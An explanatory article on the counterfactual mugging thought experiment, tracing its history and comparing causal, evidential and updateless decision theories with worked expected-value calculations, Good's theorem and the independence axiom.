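# Counterfactual Mugging and the Value of Committing to Ignore Information

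## The counterfactual mugging problem

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure of the outcome. Vladimir Nesov posed it to readers of LessWrong, a community blog about rationality, in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). An agent learns that it has lost a bet on a coin toss. It never agreed to the bet but would gladly have done so, and it must now decide whether to pay. Nobody will force it to pay, and nothing good will follow if it does. The "mugger" can appeal only to a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way.

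### The case and its stipulations

Omega, a being that reliably predicts people's choices, tells an agent that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks the agent for $100. Omega adds that if the coin had landed heads, it would have given the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. Omega can check this condition even when the coin lands heads, by predicting what the agent would have done on tails. The agent's choice to pay or refuse has no other effects.

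Nesov added several conditions to this story, mostly to rule out easy solutions. Omega is absolutely honest, so the agent can trust that the toss happened and that the $10,000 was on offer. The agent learns of the arrangement only when Omega asks for the money, so it had no chance to promise or sign anything beforehand. After a reader asked about further rounds, Nesov added that the encounter happens only once, with Omega leaving the galaxy as soon as the transaction is over.

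The coin is also deterministic. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality, so a reader might justify paying because another copy of the agent really does collect $10,000 in a branch where the coin landed heads. To rule out this reason, Nesov stipulated that the coin gives the same result in practically every branch. The coin can still be called fair in the sense that, before Omega appears, the agent has no more reason to expect tails than heads, though some readers objected that a coin like this can't be fair.

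### Two calculations

The expected value of an option is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability, so the answer depends on which probabilities the agent uses. The agent's *prior* is the set of probabilities it assigns before it receives a given piece of information. *Updating* means replacing the prior with probabilities conditional on that information and using them to choose. Here the prior probability of each side of the coin is one half. Omega asks for money only on tails, so once it asks, the updated probability of tails is 1.

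A *policy* is a plan that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. In this problem, only Omega's request calls for an action, so the agent has two policies to compare, paying if asked and refusing if asked.

| | Expected value before the toss | Expected value after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 |

Neither column contains a mistake. The $10,000 counts before the toss because heads has a prior probability of one half, and it does not count afterwards because the agent knows the coin landed tails. The same conflict would arise with a heavily loaded coin, since before the toss, paying has a higher expected value than refusing whenever the probability of heads is above 1 in 101.

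An agent that follows the first column in advance and the second when Omega asks is *dynamically inconsistent*: it prefers one action beforehand and another when the time comes, even though its basic goal of getting money hasn't changed. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a case with a similar structure, in which someone chooses between two doors. The left door leads to a transparent box containing $7, and the right door leads to two opaque boxes whose contents depend on a psychologist's prediction. The plan with the highest expected utility includes steps that do not maximise expected utility, even for someone who is certain of following the plan.

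### Newcomb's problem and the two main theories

Most of the vocabulary for discussing predictors like Omega comes from Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Nesov's post refers to an earlier post, *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, in which Omega is the predictor. Omega sets down two boxes and flies away. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B, and Omega has put the million in box B if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only that box. Omega has been right on all 100 occasions that people have observed so far.

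*Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. The agent's choice cannot change what Omega has already put in the box. Let q be the probability that box B is full. Taking only box B is then worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever q is, so a CDT agent takes both.

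*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Taking only box B is very good news, since Omega has almost certainly foreseen it. If Omega is right 99% of the time, taking only box B is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. An EDT agent therefore takes only box B, and with these payoffs would do so whenever Omega's accuracy was above 50.05%.

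Nozick observed that almost everyone finds the right answer obvious, but that people split almost evenly over what it is. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, noted that the dispute between the two theories had run for decades and that many theorists were unhappy with both. The dispute continues, and *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) examines, among other things, how leaning towards one option can change an agent's beliefs about the prediction and so make the other option look better.

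### Why both theories refuse

Although CDT and EDT disagree about some other problems, they agree about the counterfactual mugging, at least when the agent accepts the story as Nesov tells it.

For a CDT agent, paying causes the loss of $100 and has no other effect. For an EDT agent, paying is excellent evidence that Omega would have handed over $10,000 on heads. But Omega has already told the agent that the coin landed tails, so the only thing paying indicates about how much money the agent will end up with is a loss of $100. This differs from Newcomb's problem, where the agent chooses without knowing what is in box B, so its choice can be evidence about the contents.

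Both agents would nonetheless have welcomed a way to commit to paying. Nesov imagines an agent that learns of the deal in advance and signs a contract with a third party, under which it forfeits $1,000 if it refuses Omega's request for $100. After tails, the agent would rather lose $100 than $1,000, so it pays. Omega foresees this, so the agent receives $10,000 on heads. Under either theory, signing has an expected value of $4,950 before the toss. A CDT agent must sign before Omega makes its prediction, since only then can signing cause a favourable one. Any penalty above $100 would also work, and the agent never has to pay it.

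In Nesov's case, the agent has no chance to bind itself beforehand. Nesov writes that only the agent's "ritual of cognition" stands between Omega and the $100. The puzzle is whether the agent should act as if it had bound itself.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), which uses causal diagrams to compare decision theories, separates two changes an agent must make to act as it would ideally have precommitted to act. It must select a decision rule instead of a single decision, and it must stop conditioning on what it has observed. The counterfactual mugging shows why the first change is not enough without the second. An agent that evaluates the policy "pay if asked" with its updated probabilities gives tails a probability of 1, finds that the policy is worth −$100, and still refuses. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, which Dai first set out in *Towards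 a New Decision Theory*, makes both changes.

### The beggar and the god

Later work usually traces the problem to Nesov, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) does, but a version of it is at least two years older. A commenter under Nesov's post pointed to a 2007 report by the philosopher Kenny Easwaran about the ideas of Josh von Korff, then a graduate student in physics at Berkeley. (The commenter wrote that von Korff "reinvents" counterfactual mugging, which gets the order backwards.)

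Von Korff's story takes place in ancient Greece. Every day a traveller on the road meets either a beggar or a god. The traveller can choose whether to give a beggar a penny. A god gives the traveller a gold coin if and only if the traveller would have given a penny if they had met a beggar instead. A traveller who cares only about money and meets a beggar seems to have no reason to give up the penny.

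Von Korff came to this from the general rule that an agent should plan all its future decisions to maximise its expected utility as things stand now, and then stick to the plan. The rule appealed to him because it gave the answers he wanted in two familiar cases. Under it, an agent should take one box in Newcomb's problem, and may smoke in the "smoking lesion" case, where a hidden condition causes both cancer and a taste for cigarettes, so that smoking is a bad sign but does no harm. By the same rule, the traveller on the road in Greece should give the penny. If a gold coin is worth 1,000 pennies and the chance of meeting a god is g, the plan to give is worth 1,000g − (1 − g) pennies a day, which is positive once gods make up more than 1 in 1,001 encounters.

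Easwaran found the recommendation very odd from the point of view of someone facing a beggar. He also recorded von Korff's defence that if this were the only way to get food, people would see the generous doing well, and generosity would spread.

That defence is a good one for von Korff's version of the story, but it depends on the traveller using the road again, and Nesov's agent faces the choice only once.

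### Ordinary reasons to pay

Much of the discussion under Nesov's post concerned reasons for paying that have nothing to do with the problem. The most popular was that the encounter might be repeated. One reader calculated how likely a repeat must be to justify paying. A future encounter has an expected value of $4,950 to an agent that will pay. If paying $100 today is what makes the agent pay next time, then paying is worthwhile as long as the chance of another encounter is above about 2% ($100 divided by $4,950).

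Even this is not straightforward, because Omega predicts what the agent will do and does not consider what it did last time. As Nesov himself argued in the thread, an agent could therefore refuse today, resolve to pay from tomorrow, and lose nothing. Repetition gives a CDT agent a reason to pay only if paying today helps to bring about payment later, for instance by forming a habit. For an EDT agent, it is enough that today's choice is a good sign of later ones. If the agent knows which round is last, it has nothing to gain by paying in that round. Omega can foresee that refusal, so the agent gains nothing by paying in the round before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. These complications concern money that the agent might still win, and in Nesov's case there is no such money.

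Reputation works in much the same way. One reader proposed an everyday version of the problem, in which a company sells $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize until only two are left, one of them the winner. The company comes to your house while you are out. Your neighbour Bob buys a ticket for you, picks the wrong one, and later asks for his $100 back. Several readers thought you should pay him, and it's hard to disagree. But Bob is a friend, and you would like him to do the same again. As one reply pointed out, the $100 is partly an investment in that friendship. With Omega, there is no friendship to protect and no audience. There is also no sign that Bob would have withheld the winnings from someone who wouldn't have repaid him, and that condition is what gives you a reason to pay Omega.

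Doubts about Omega are less clear-cut because they can favor either paying or refusing. The obvious doubt is that Omega might be a con artist, which is a reason to keep the money. One reader compared a $5,000 expected gain from being a payer with a $50 expected cost, and concluded that being one is worthwhile only if there is at least a 1% chance that Omega is both accurate and trustworthy. The chance would probably be lower for a stranger who told this story in the street. Readers who have agreed to trust Omega for the sake of argument may still distrust it out of habit, which may partly explain why refusing seems intuitive.

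A different doubt favours paying. The agent may be a simulation that Omega is running to make its prediction. In that case the coin may really have landed heads, and paying would cause Omega to give $10,000 to the original. Suppose the agent cares about the original's money as its own and puts the chance of being the simulation at s. Paying is then worth $10,000 × s − $100 × (1 − s), which is positive when s is above 1 in 101. An agent that takes this possibility seriously can pay on purely causal grounds, without ignoring anything it has learned. But Omega need not simulate anyone. One reply in the thread suggested that Omega might make its prediction by checking which decision theory the agent follows. In the problem Nesov meant to pose, the agent must be sure that it is the real one, that the coin landed tails, and that it will gain nothing by paying the $100.

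## When acting on new information is the best plan, and why this case is an exception

In most decisions, the plan that looks best in advance calls for the same act that looks best at the time, so people have little reason to distinguish the two. A short proof shows why they usually agree, but it relies on an assumption about payoffs that holds for weather forecasts and horse races and fails for Omega's offer.

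### Why updating usually produces the best policy

Suppose the world could be in any of several states. Let P(s) be the prior probability of state s, and let o(s) be what the agent observes in that state. Different states can produce the same observation, so the agent may still be unsure of the state afterwards. A policy π assigns an action π(o) to every observation o, and u(s, π) is the utility that an agent with policy π gets if the state is s. Before the agent has observed anything, the expected utility of its policy is

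EU(π) = Σ P(s) u(s, π), summed over all states s.

Now assume that u depends on the policy only through the action the agent takes in s itself. What the policy prescribes for other observations then makes no difference to the payoff in s. Payoffs like this are *separable*. Let v(s, a) be the payoff of action a in state s. Grouping the states by observation gives

EU(π) = Σ V(π(o), o), summed over all observations o,

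where V(a, o) is the sum of P(s) v(s, a) over just those states in which the agent observes o.

Each term V(π(o), o) contains the action for only one observation, so the agent can maximise the total by maximising each term separately. Within a term, P(s) equals P(o) × P(s | o), the prior probability of the observation times the updated probability of the state. P(o) is the same whatever the agent does, so the best action maximises the sum of P(s | o) v(s, a), which is the action's expected utility under the updated probabilities. An agent that updates on what it sees and then maximises expected utility will therefore carry out the best policy without comparing policies.

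### Good's theorem

Similar reasoning explains why free information is usually worth having. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent never lowers its expected utility by getting free information before it chooses. Frank Ramsey had already proved this in a note that wasn't published until 1990, as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, identifies Hosiasson's 1931 work as another forerunner.

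An agent that gets no information has to take the same action whatever it would have observed. Let a* be the best such action, the one with the highest total of V(a, o) over all observations. An agent that looks first can choose a different action for each observation. It can always choose a*, so its best action for each observation is at least as good as a*. Looking first therefore gives a total at least as high as not looking, and a higher one if the agent might observe something that makes another action better than a*.

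For example, a market trader must decide whether to set up outdoors or in a covered hall. Outdoors, she makes $600 on a dry day and $100 on a wet one. In the hall, she makes $350 either way. The chance of a dry day is 60%, so setting up outdoors is worth 0.6 × $600 + 0.4 × $100 = $400 on average, and without more information she should set up there. But she can check a free forecast, which is right on 80% of dry days and 80% of wet days. With two possible forecasts and two places to set up, she has four possible policies.

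| If the forecast is dry | If the forecast is wet | Expected takings |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoors | Outdoors | $400 |
| Hall | Hall | $350 |
| Outdoors | Hall | $450 |
| Hall | Outdoors | $300 |

She can find the best policy without this table. A dry forecast raises the chance of a dry day to about 86%, which makes outdoors worth about $529. A wet forecast lowers it to about 27%, which makes outdoors worth about $236, so she should move into the hall. The forecast will sometimes be wrong, but on average it is worth $50 a day. If it were right only 60% of the time, outdoors would be worth exactly $350 after a wet forecast, the same as the hall, and she would neither gain nor lose by checking.

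Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* sets out what the proof assumes. The agent maximises expected utility and updates by conditional probability. The information costs nothing, and it tells the agent exactly which of several mutually exclusive possibilities is true. Getting it does not affect anything the payoffs depend on. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* (2021) adds that the agent must be certain that it will update and maximise after learning the information.

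These assumptions are easy to overlook because they nearly always hold, and some people treat the theorem as having no exceptions. The philosopher Gregory Wheeler describes Bayesian "lore" that every apparent exception involves a hidden downside to learning. A plot summary that spoils a crime novel, one of Schwarz's cases, fits that description well, but Omega's offer fits it less well.

### The payoff on heads

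In Nesov's problem the states are heads and tails, and the agent observes a request only on tails. On tails, the payoff depends on what the agent does, as usual. On heads, it depends on what the agent's policy prescribes for a request that the agent never receives. The payoffs are therefore not separable. If a is the policy's response to the request, then

EU(π) = ½ u(heads, a) + ½ u(tails, a).

The heads and tails terms of the expected utility both depend on whether the agent would pay on tails, so the agent can't maximise them separately. Updating on tails removes the heads term, which is the only one that favours paying.

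Good's theorem fails along with separability. Suppose the agent can either fix its answer before the toss or wait until it has seen the coin. If it fixes its answer, it will choose to pay, which is worth $4,950. If it waits and then updates, it will refuse on tails. Omega foresees this, so waiting is worth $0. The agent is better off choosing without seeing the result of the toss, even though that information is free and accurate. The theorem assumes that getting information doesn't affect anything the payoffs depend on. That assumption fails here because waiting makes the agent one that would refuse, which changes Omega's prediction.

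Ahmed and Salow have an analogy for Good's proof that also helps to explain the exception. Suppose a government wants to maximise total income. If it gives each state the tax regime that is best for that state, the total will be at least as high as under any single national regime. But if incomes in Alabama depended on the tax regime in Wyoming, giving each state the regime that is best for it could lower the total. An agent that updates before answering Omega makes the same kind of mistake, at least when judged by the prior.

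An agent that would still pay after seeing tails loses nothing by looking at the coin, so the $4,950 loss comes from how an agent acts on the information, not from learning it.

Ahmed and Salow propose a more modest principle, *Conditionality*, which holds up better. Under this principle, an agent should make its action depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so for free. The agent then chooses among all the possible policies for responding to the answers, like the trader's four. These include responding the same way to every answer, so the agent keeps every option it already had, and the best policy can't be worse than the best of those options. Ordinarily, an agent can carry out the best policy by learning the answer and then doing what seems best. In the counterfactual mugging, the best policy is "pay if asked", and an agent that updates after tails won't carry it out.

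The model can also fail when the agent's policy affects what the agent is likely to see, because it assumes that o(s) is the same for every policy. This happens in a variant of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. Omega puts the million in box B if and only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing the box full, would take only that box. If Omega is 99% accurate, an agent that takes only box B when it is full, and both boxes when B is empty, can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. An agent that always takes both can expect about $11,000. Yet anyone who updates on seeing a full box B will take both, because that is worth an extra $1,000.

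The variant only makes sense if Omega predicts how the agent would respond to a full box, not just its eventual decision. Otherwise, an agent could make every prediction wrong by resolving to take box B alone exactly when it is empty. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* draws the general lesson that accurate predictions should depend on an agent's decision rule, not its decision. Nesov's problem already meets this condition, since Omega predicts how the agent would respond to a request.

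### How accurate Omega must be

Nesov's Omega is a reliable predictor, but the case for the policy of paying needs very little reliability. Let q be the probability that Omega predicts the agent correctly, whichever policy the agent has. Let h be the prior probability of heads, R the reward and C the cost of paying. An agent that would pay gets R on heads if Omega is right, and loses C on tails. An agent that would refuse gets R on heads only if Omega is wrong. So

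EU(pay) = hqR − (1 − h)C

EU(refuse) = h(1 − q)R.

Paying is the better policy when the difference between them is positive, which is to say when

h(2q − 1)R > (1 − h)C.

With a fair coin, h and 1 − h cancel, leaving (2q − 1)R > C. For a reward of $10,000 and a cost of $100, q must exceed 0.505. An Omega that was right 51% of the time would therefore be accurate enough, since paying would have an expected value of $2,500 and refusing $2,450. At 99% accuracy, the figures are $4,900 and $50.

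If Omega is perfect, the condition becomes hR > (1 − h)C. With the standard sums, this gives the loaded-coin threshold of 1 in 101. A less accurate Omega requires a more favourable coin or a larger reward.

| Omega's accuracy (q) | Heads must be more likely than (standard sums) | Reward must exceed (fair coin, $100 cost) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.99% | $100 |
| 90% | 1.2% | $125 |
| 60% | 4.8% | $500 |
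| 51% | 33.3% | $5,000 |

These figures treat each dollar as equally valuable. For an agent that would miss $100 badly, R and C should stand for utilities, and the thresholds would be higher.

A single figure for accuracy can be misleading, though, because Omega may be better at recognising one kind of agent than the other. Suppose Omega expects payment with probability x from an agent that would pay, and with probability y from an agent that would refuse. The condition is then h(x − y)R > (1 − h)C. With a fair coin and the standard sums, x only has to be more than one percentage point higher than y. But if Omega simply expects everyone to refuse, and 95% of people do, it will be right 95% of the time even though x and y are both zero and nobody has any reason to pay. The case for paying depends on how much the agent's policy changes the probability of a favourable prediction, and a good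 track record is only indirect evidence of that.

### The independence axiom

All of these calculations rank policies by expected utility. Some writers have argued that an agent that pays Omega has already abandoned one of the axioms of expected utility theory. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* derives the theory from four axioms: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. *Independence* concerns lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities. It requires that an agent prefer lottery A to lottery B if and only if it also prefers "A with probability p, otherwise C" to "B with probability p, otherwise C". Both options include C, so what C is shouldn't affect which one the agent prefers.

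The best-known violation is the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Adding an 89% chance of $1 million to both options turns the second into a certain $1 million and leaves the first with a 1% chance of paying nothing. Most people then choose the certain million, even though the same thing was added to both options.

The suspicion that independence might also fail in problems like Nesov's predates updateless decision theory. Dai (2009), in *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, explained that the axiom lets an agent work out the utility of a choice in one possible world without considering the others, but doubted that it made sense for uncertainty about where one is within a world. In Dai's example, someone copies you in your sleep, and you and your copy wake up in identical rooms. You want at least one of you to get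 an effective vaccine, but you don't know whether A or B works. One button gives vaccine A, another gives B, and a third gives A to the original and B to the copy. You should press the third button. The value of getting vaccine A in one room depends on what happens in the other, so you can't evaluate the rooms separately and then average them.

Nesov replied that the problem extends to every kind of uncertainty, because what happens in one possible world can matter to another. He said agents should compare whole strategies. Another reader recast the vaccine example as a game in which two players win if they press buttons for different numbers, and couldn't see what was puzzling about it. Dai agreed that the paradox disappeared in that form, since game theory already allows for interactions between players. The exchange suggests that the difficulty came from assigning values to the parts of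 a plan, and that expected utility could still apply to the whole plan.

*On The Independence Axiom* (2026), a LessWrong post, repeats the charge that updateless agents violate independence, but argues that rational agents can do without the axiom. It quotes a 2022 comment by the researcher Scott Garrabrant that "the concept of expected utility maximization is a mistake", because arguments for it assume that agents stop caring about possible worlds that their observations have ruled out. According to the post, independence likewise requires agents to evaluate each branch separately. An updateless agent evaluates its policy across all branches at once, so it must violate the axiom.

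The agent's preferences in Nesov's problem do not violate the independence axiom. After tails, the agent would rather have $0 than lose $100, if those were the only things at stake. Before the toss, it prefers an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $10,000 to a certain $0. These preferences would violate independence only if the heads branch were the same under both policies, but the agent gets $10,000 there if it would pay on tails and nothing if it would refuse. One can test the axiom properly by adding an outcome that is common to both policies. If there is a 90% chance that Omega never turns up and the agent finds $50 instead, paying is better by $495 rather than $4,950, but it is still better, as independence requires.

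A reply under the post similarly argues that an updateless agent obeys independence when it chooses a policy. The agent has an ordinary utility function but applies it to policies, not single acts. A commenter on Demski's earlier post, *Two Types of Updatelessness*, had argued that this needs no change to the standard theory. In Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory, an "act" is any function from the things an agent doesn't control to the things it cares about. "Pay if asked" is such a function, since it yields $10,000 on heads and −$100 on tails.

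The 2026 post nearly concedes this. It discusses an imaginary genie that chooses between complete plans for every possible situation, and accepts that independence is "very nearly trivially true" for the genie. But an updateless agent also chooses between complete plans. When challenged, the post's author agreed that such an agent's preferences between policies could satisfy independence, but maintained that the axiom still fails for individual choices, where economists usually apply it.

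At that level, the agent does give something up, which is more accurately called *consequentialism*. In decision theory, this means that an agent's later preferences do not depend on past actions, forgone payoffs or events that didn't happen. The economist Spyros Galanis distinguishes it from dynamic consistency, under which the plan that was best in advance stays best. An agent that pays Omega keeps its plan but gives up consequentialism, because it pays for the sake of a heads branch that didn't happen. The post relies on economist Peter Hammond's 1988 result that dynamic consistency and consequentialism together imply independence. That result doesn't imply that an agent without consequentialism must violate independence, and the agent in Nesov's problem satisfies independence without it.

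The defence shows only that paying is compatible with independence. It gives no reason why an agent that ranks policies must satisfy the axiom, and Dai said in a reply to the post that the original proposal had used expected utility only as a placeholder when dealing with mathematical uncertainty. Not every way of ranking policies favours paying. An agent that judged each policy by its worst possible payoff would violate independence, and it would choose to refuse Omega even before the toss, because the worst result of paying is a loss of $100 and the worst result of refusing is $0.

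## How updateless decision theory reaches its answer

Comparing policies before the toss favours paying, but Nesov's agent hears about the toss only after the coin has landed. It needs a procedure it can run at that point that still gives the answer it would have chosen in advance. Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) does this by keeping possible worlds in the calculation even after an observation rules them out, so the agent doesn't have to imagine itself back at an earlier time.

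### The agent as a program

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai treats the agent as a program, S. Its input X is a string of bits containing all the agent's memories and sensory data, and its output Y is the decision. To choose an output, the agent considers what would happen if S returned Y on input X instead of another output Z.

Some of the consequences are direct. If another program runs S on X as one of its steps, it will receive Y. Other consequences are logical. Suppose a second program always gives the same output as S, perhaps because it is S rewritten in another programming language. If S returns Y on X, the second program must too, even if the two never interact. A good predictor's model of the agent is a program like this, or close to one.

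Dai then treats the whole universe as a program that runs S inside it. The agent doesn't know which program that is, so it works with a list of candidates, called *world programs* (P₁, P₂, P₃, …). Running a world program from start to finish produces an execution history. The agent's utility function U assigns a value to each combination of histories E = (E₁, E₂, E₃, …), one for each world program.

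The agent also needs some way to estimate how its output would affect these histories. Dai calls this its "mathematical intuition" and leaves open how it would work. McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes it as a function M(X, Y, E), the probability that the world programs would have the histories E if S returned Y on input X. For each possible output, the agent calculates

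EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) U(E), summed over all combinations of histories E,

and returns the output with the highest total.

In the simplest case, the agent values each world program's history independently of what happens in the others. U then splits into a utility for each history and a weight for each program, and these weights act as prior probabilities. Dai's agent keeps the weights fixed, whereas an agent that updated would set the weight of every program that conflicts with X to zero and scale up the rest. Dai's agent looks for places where a world program runs S on X, and for anything else that depends logically on the result. A program that contains neither will have the same history whatever the agent chooses, so the agent can leave it out of the comparison.

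### The program for counterfactual mugging

Dai wrote the counterfactual mugging as a world program of eight short lines. The post has the coin the other way round from Nesov's version. With Nesov's labels, the program takes the result of the toss and does the following:

1. It sets the agent's balance to $100.
2. If the coin landed tails, it runs S on the input "tails". If S returns "give $100", it subtracts $100 from the balance.
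3. If the coin landed heads, it runs Omega's prediction procedure to find out what S would return on the input "tails". If the prediction is "give $100", it adds $10,000 to the balance.

The agent considers two runs of this program, one for each side of the coin, and gives each a weight of one half. Suppose the agent receives the input "tails" and is considering the output "give $100". In the tails run, step 2 applies and the balance falls to $0. In the heads run, the program skips step 2, so S pays nothing. But step 3 depends on what S would return on "tails", so if Omega is a perfect predictor, the balance rises to $10,100.

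| Output on "tails" | Balance in the tails run | Balance in the heads run | Expected balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give $100 | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

Giving the money is better by $4,950, the same margin as before the toss. Dai does not assume that Omega is perfect, so the agent has to examine the prediction procedure and estimate how much its own output would affect the result. With these sums, even a slight effect is enough to make giving the better choice.

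An agent that updated on "tails" would delete the heads run, compare losing $0 with losing $100, and refuse to pay. The updateless algorithm contains no argument against deleting that run. Dai describes the world programs as the ones the agent "cares about", and the weight of one half on each run is part of the agent's preferences from the start. Someone who thinks an agent should stop caring about heads once it has seen tails will therefore reject the setup, even if they accept the calculation.

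### Prediction without updating

Dai's second example shows that an agent like this can learn from evidence, and it would be a serious defect if it could not. An urn contains five red balls and five white ones, and someone draws them one at a time without replacement. Before each draw, the agent gives a probability that the next ball will be red. Its score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that appears, which is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and far below zero for a confident wrong one. The balls can come out in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, all with equal weight.

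Suppose the first two balls are red. A Bayesian would discard every order that doesn't begin with two reds, note that three of the remaining eight balls are red, and answer 3/8 = 0.375. Dai's agent keeps all the orders and looks for the output on "red, red" that gives the best average score. There are 806,400 orders that begin with two reds. The third ball is red in 302,400 of them and white in 504,000. If the agent answers p, its answer adds

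302,400 × log p + 504,000 × log(1 − p)

to the total score. The other 2,822,400 orders never run S on "red, red", so their scores don't depend on p. The total is highest when p is 302,400 ÷ 806,400, which is 0.375 again.

The same reasoning works at every draw. In a sample run that Dai printed, the balls came out red, red, white, white, red, red, red, white, white, white. The agent's predicted probabilities for red were 0.5, 0.444, 0.375, 0.429, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25, then zero for the last three draws, when only white balls were left. Its total score was about −7.98. Any other order would have given the same total, because the probabilities the agent gives to the colours it sees always multiply to 1/252, where 252 is the number of possible colour sequences.

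The agent matches the Bayesian here because the payoffs are separable, as in the proof that updating usually produces the best policy. This means that the score in one order never depends on what the agent would have predicted after a history that didn't occur in that order. The two stop matching if Omega introduces such a dependence. Suppose Omega adds one point in every order that begins with a white ball if it predicts that the agent would answer 0.9 after two reds. Half of the orders begin with white, so the bonus is worth 0.5 points on average, while answering 0.9 after two reds loses only about 0.26. Dai's agent would therefore answer 0.9. It would have no more reason than before to expect a red ball, so its answer would no longer report what it expects.

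### What the agent does with its observations

An updateless agent's actions can depend on what it observes, although the name is often misread to mean that it ignores its observations. The agent at the urn changes its prediction after almost every ball. In the counterfactual mugging, the agent hands over $100 if Omega asks and keeps its money otherwise. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, it takes only box B if B is full and both boxes if B is empty.

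The agent uses an observation to identify which of its outputs it is now choosing. After two reds, it is choosing what S returns on "red, red", and it can ignore what S returns on "white". It still gives the other worlds as much weight as it did before the observation.

An updateless agent loses no flexibility by selecting policies. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point out that such an agent can always act as if it had updated, because "after each observation, do what updating recommends" is itself a policy. So if updating would produce the best results according to the prior, an updateless agent will behave exactly as if it had updated. An agent that updates, however, can't always imitate one that selects policies.

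### Choosing a whole policy

The 2009 algorithm chooses one output for the input it has received. Dai had assumed that choosing well for each input would produce the best policy overall, but in 2010 found a case in which it might not.

Omega tells you that it has copied you and given one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Your number is 1. Each copy must choose option A or option B without communicating. Each gets $10 if they choose different options and nothing otherwise.

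The agent must estimate what its output on "1" implies about its output on "2". If it thinks that choosing A would mean the other copy also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B would mean the other copy chooses B, so both options look worthless. If it instead thinks that choosing A would mean the other copy chooses B, and vice versa, both options look worth $10. The agent then has to break the tie, and it might as well choose A. But the other copy reasons and breaks the tie in the same way, so both choose A and get nothing.

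Dai's revised algorithm puts the input aside at first and compares complete mappings from inputs to outputs.

| Output on "1" | Output on "2" | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

There is still a tie, but now it is between two mappings that both work. Each copy does the same calculation on the same list, so both choose the same mapping, say the third. Each copy looks at its number only after that. Copy 1 then chooses A, copy 2 chooses B, and they get $10 each.

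McAllister presents both versions, which Dai calls UDT1 and UDT1.1. In UDT1.1, the mathematical intuition function M(f, E) gives the probability of histories E if the agent implemented the mapping f. The agent finds the mapping f* with the highest expected utility, which it can do before receiving any input, and then returns f*(X) for input X.

The original algorithm can still succeed in Dai's example if its mathematical intuition happens to treat "copy 1 chooses A" and "copy 2 chooses B" as settled facts. Each copy's best response is then to do its own part, and both get paid. But this coordination depends on a built-in assumption, and a different assumption could lead to a worse result. Suppose someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result, and offers it $10 or $20, but pays nothing if the agent would have chosen differently on the other result. An agent that assumes it would choose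 $10 on the other result does best to choose $10 now. If it compares whole mappings instead, it chooses $20 on both results.

The revision makes no difference to the counterfactual mugging, where the program calls S on only one input. In general, though, it makes the calculation much larger. An agent that receives ten yes-or-no observations and then chooses between two actions has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs, so it must compare 2¹⁰²⁴ mappings, or about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. Dai presented even the first algorithm as a brute-force search only to keep it simple. Both versions define which output is best, but a real agent would need a more efficient way to find it.

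### How to evaluate an action

Whether to update is a separate question from what it means for an outcome to depend on an action. People often discuss the two together because UDT departs from both CDT and EDT, but an agent can change its answer to one without changing its answer to the other.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that the field still lacks a common modelling language and precisely defines the two main theories, EDT and CDT. EDT evaluates an act by the average utility among agents who actually perform it. CDT evaluates it by the average utility that would result if an outside intervention made every agent perform it. Under both theories, the agent relies on its own model of these averages, which may be wrong.

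The smoking lesion case, where a hidden lesion causes both smoking and cancer, shows how EDT and CDT differ. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, value smoking at $1,000 and avoiding cancer at $1,000,000, and give people a 99% chance of cancer with the lesion and a 1% chance without it. If everyone with the lesion smokes and no one else does, smokers average 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000 and non-smokers average $990,000, so an EDT agent doesn't smoke. But making someone smoke wouldn't change whether they have the lesion and would leave them $1,000 better off, so a CDT agent smokes.

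These are the same figures as in Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 99% of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares nonetheless think an agent should smoke in the lesion problem and take only box B in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor has a model of how the agent decides and the lesion does not. They compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but it makes no sense to imagine one of them working properly and showing a different answer while the other still shows 7336.

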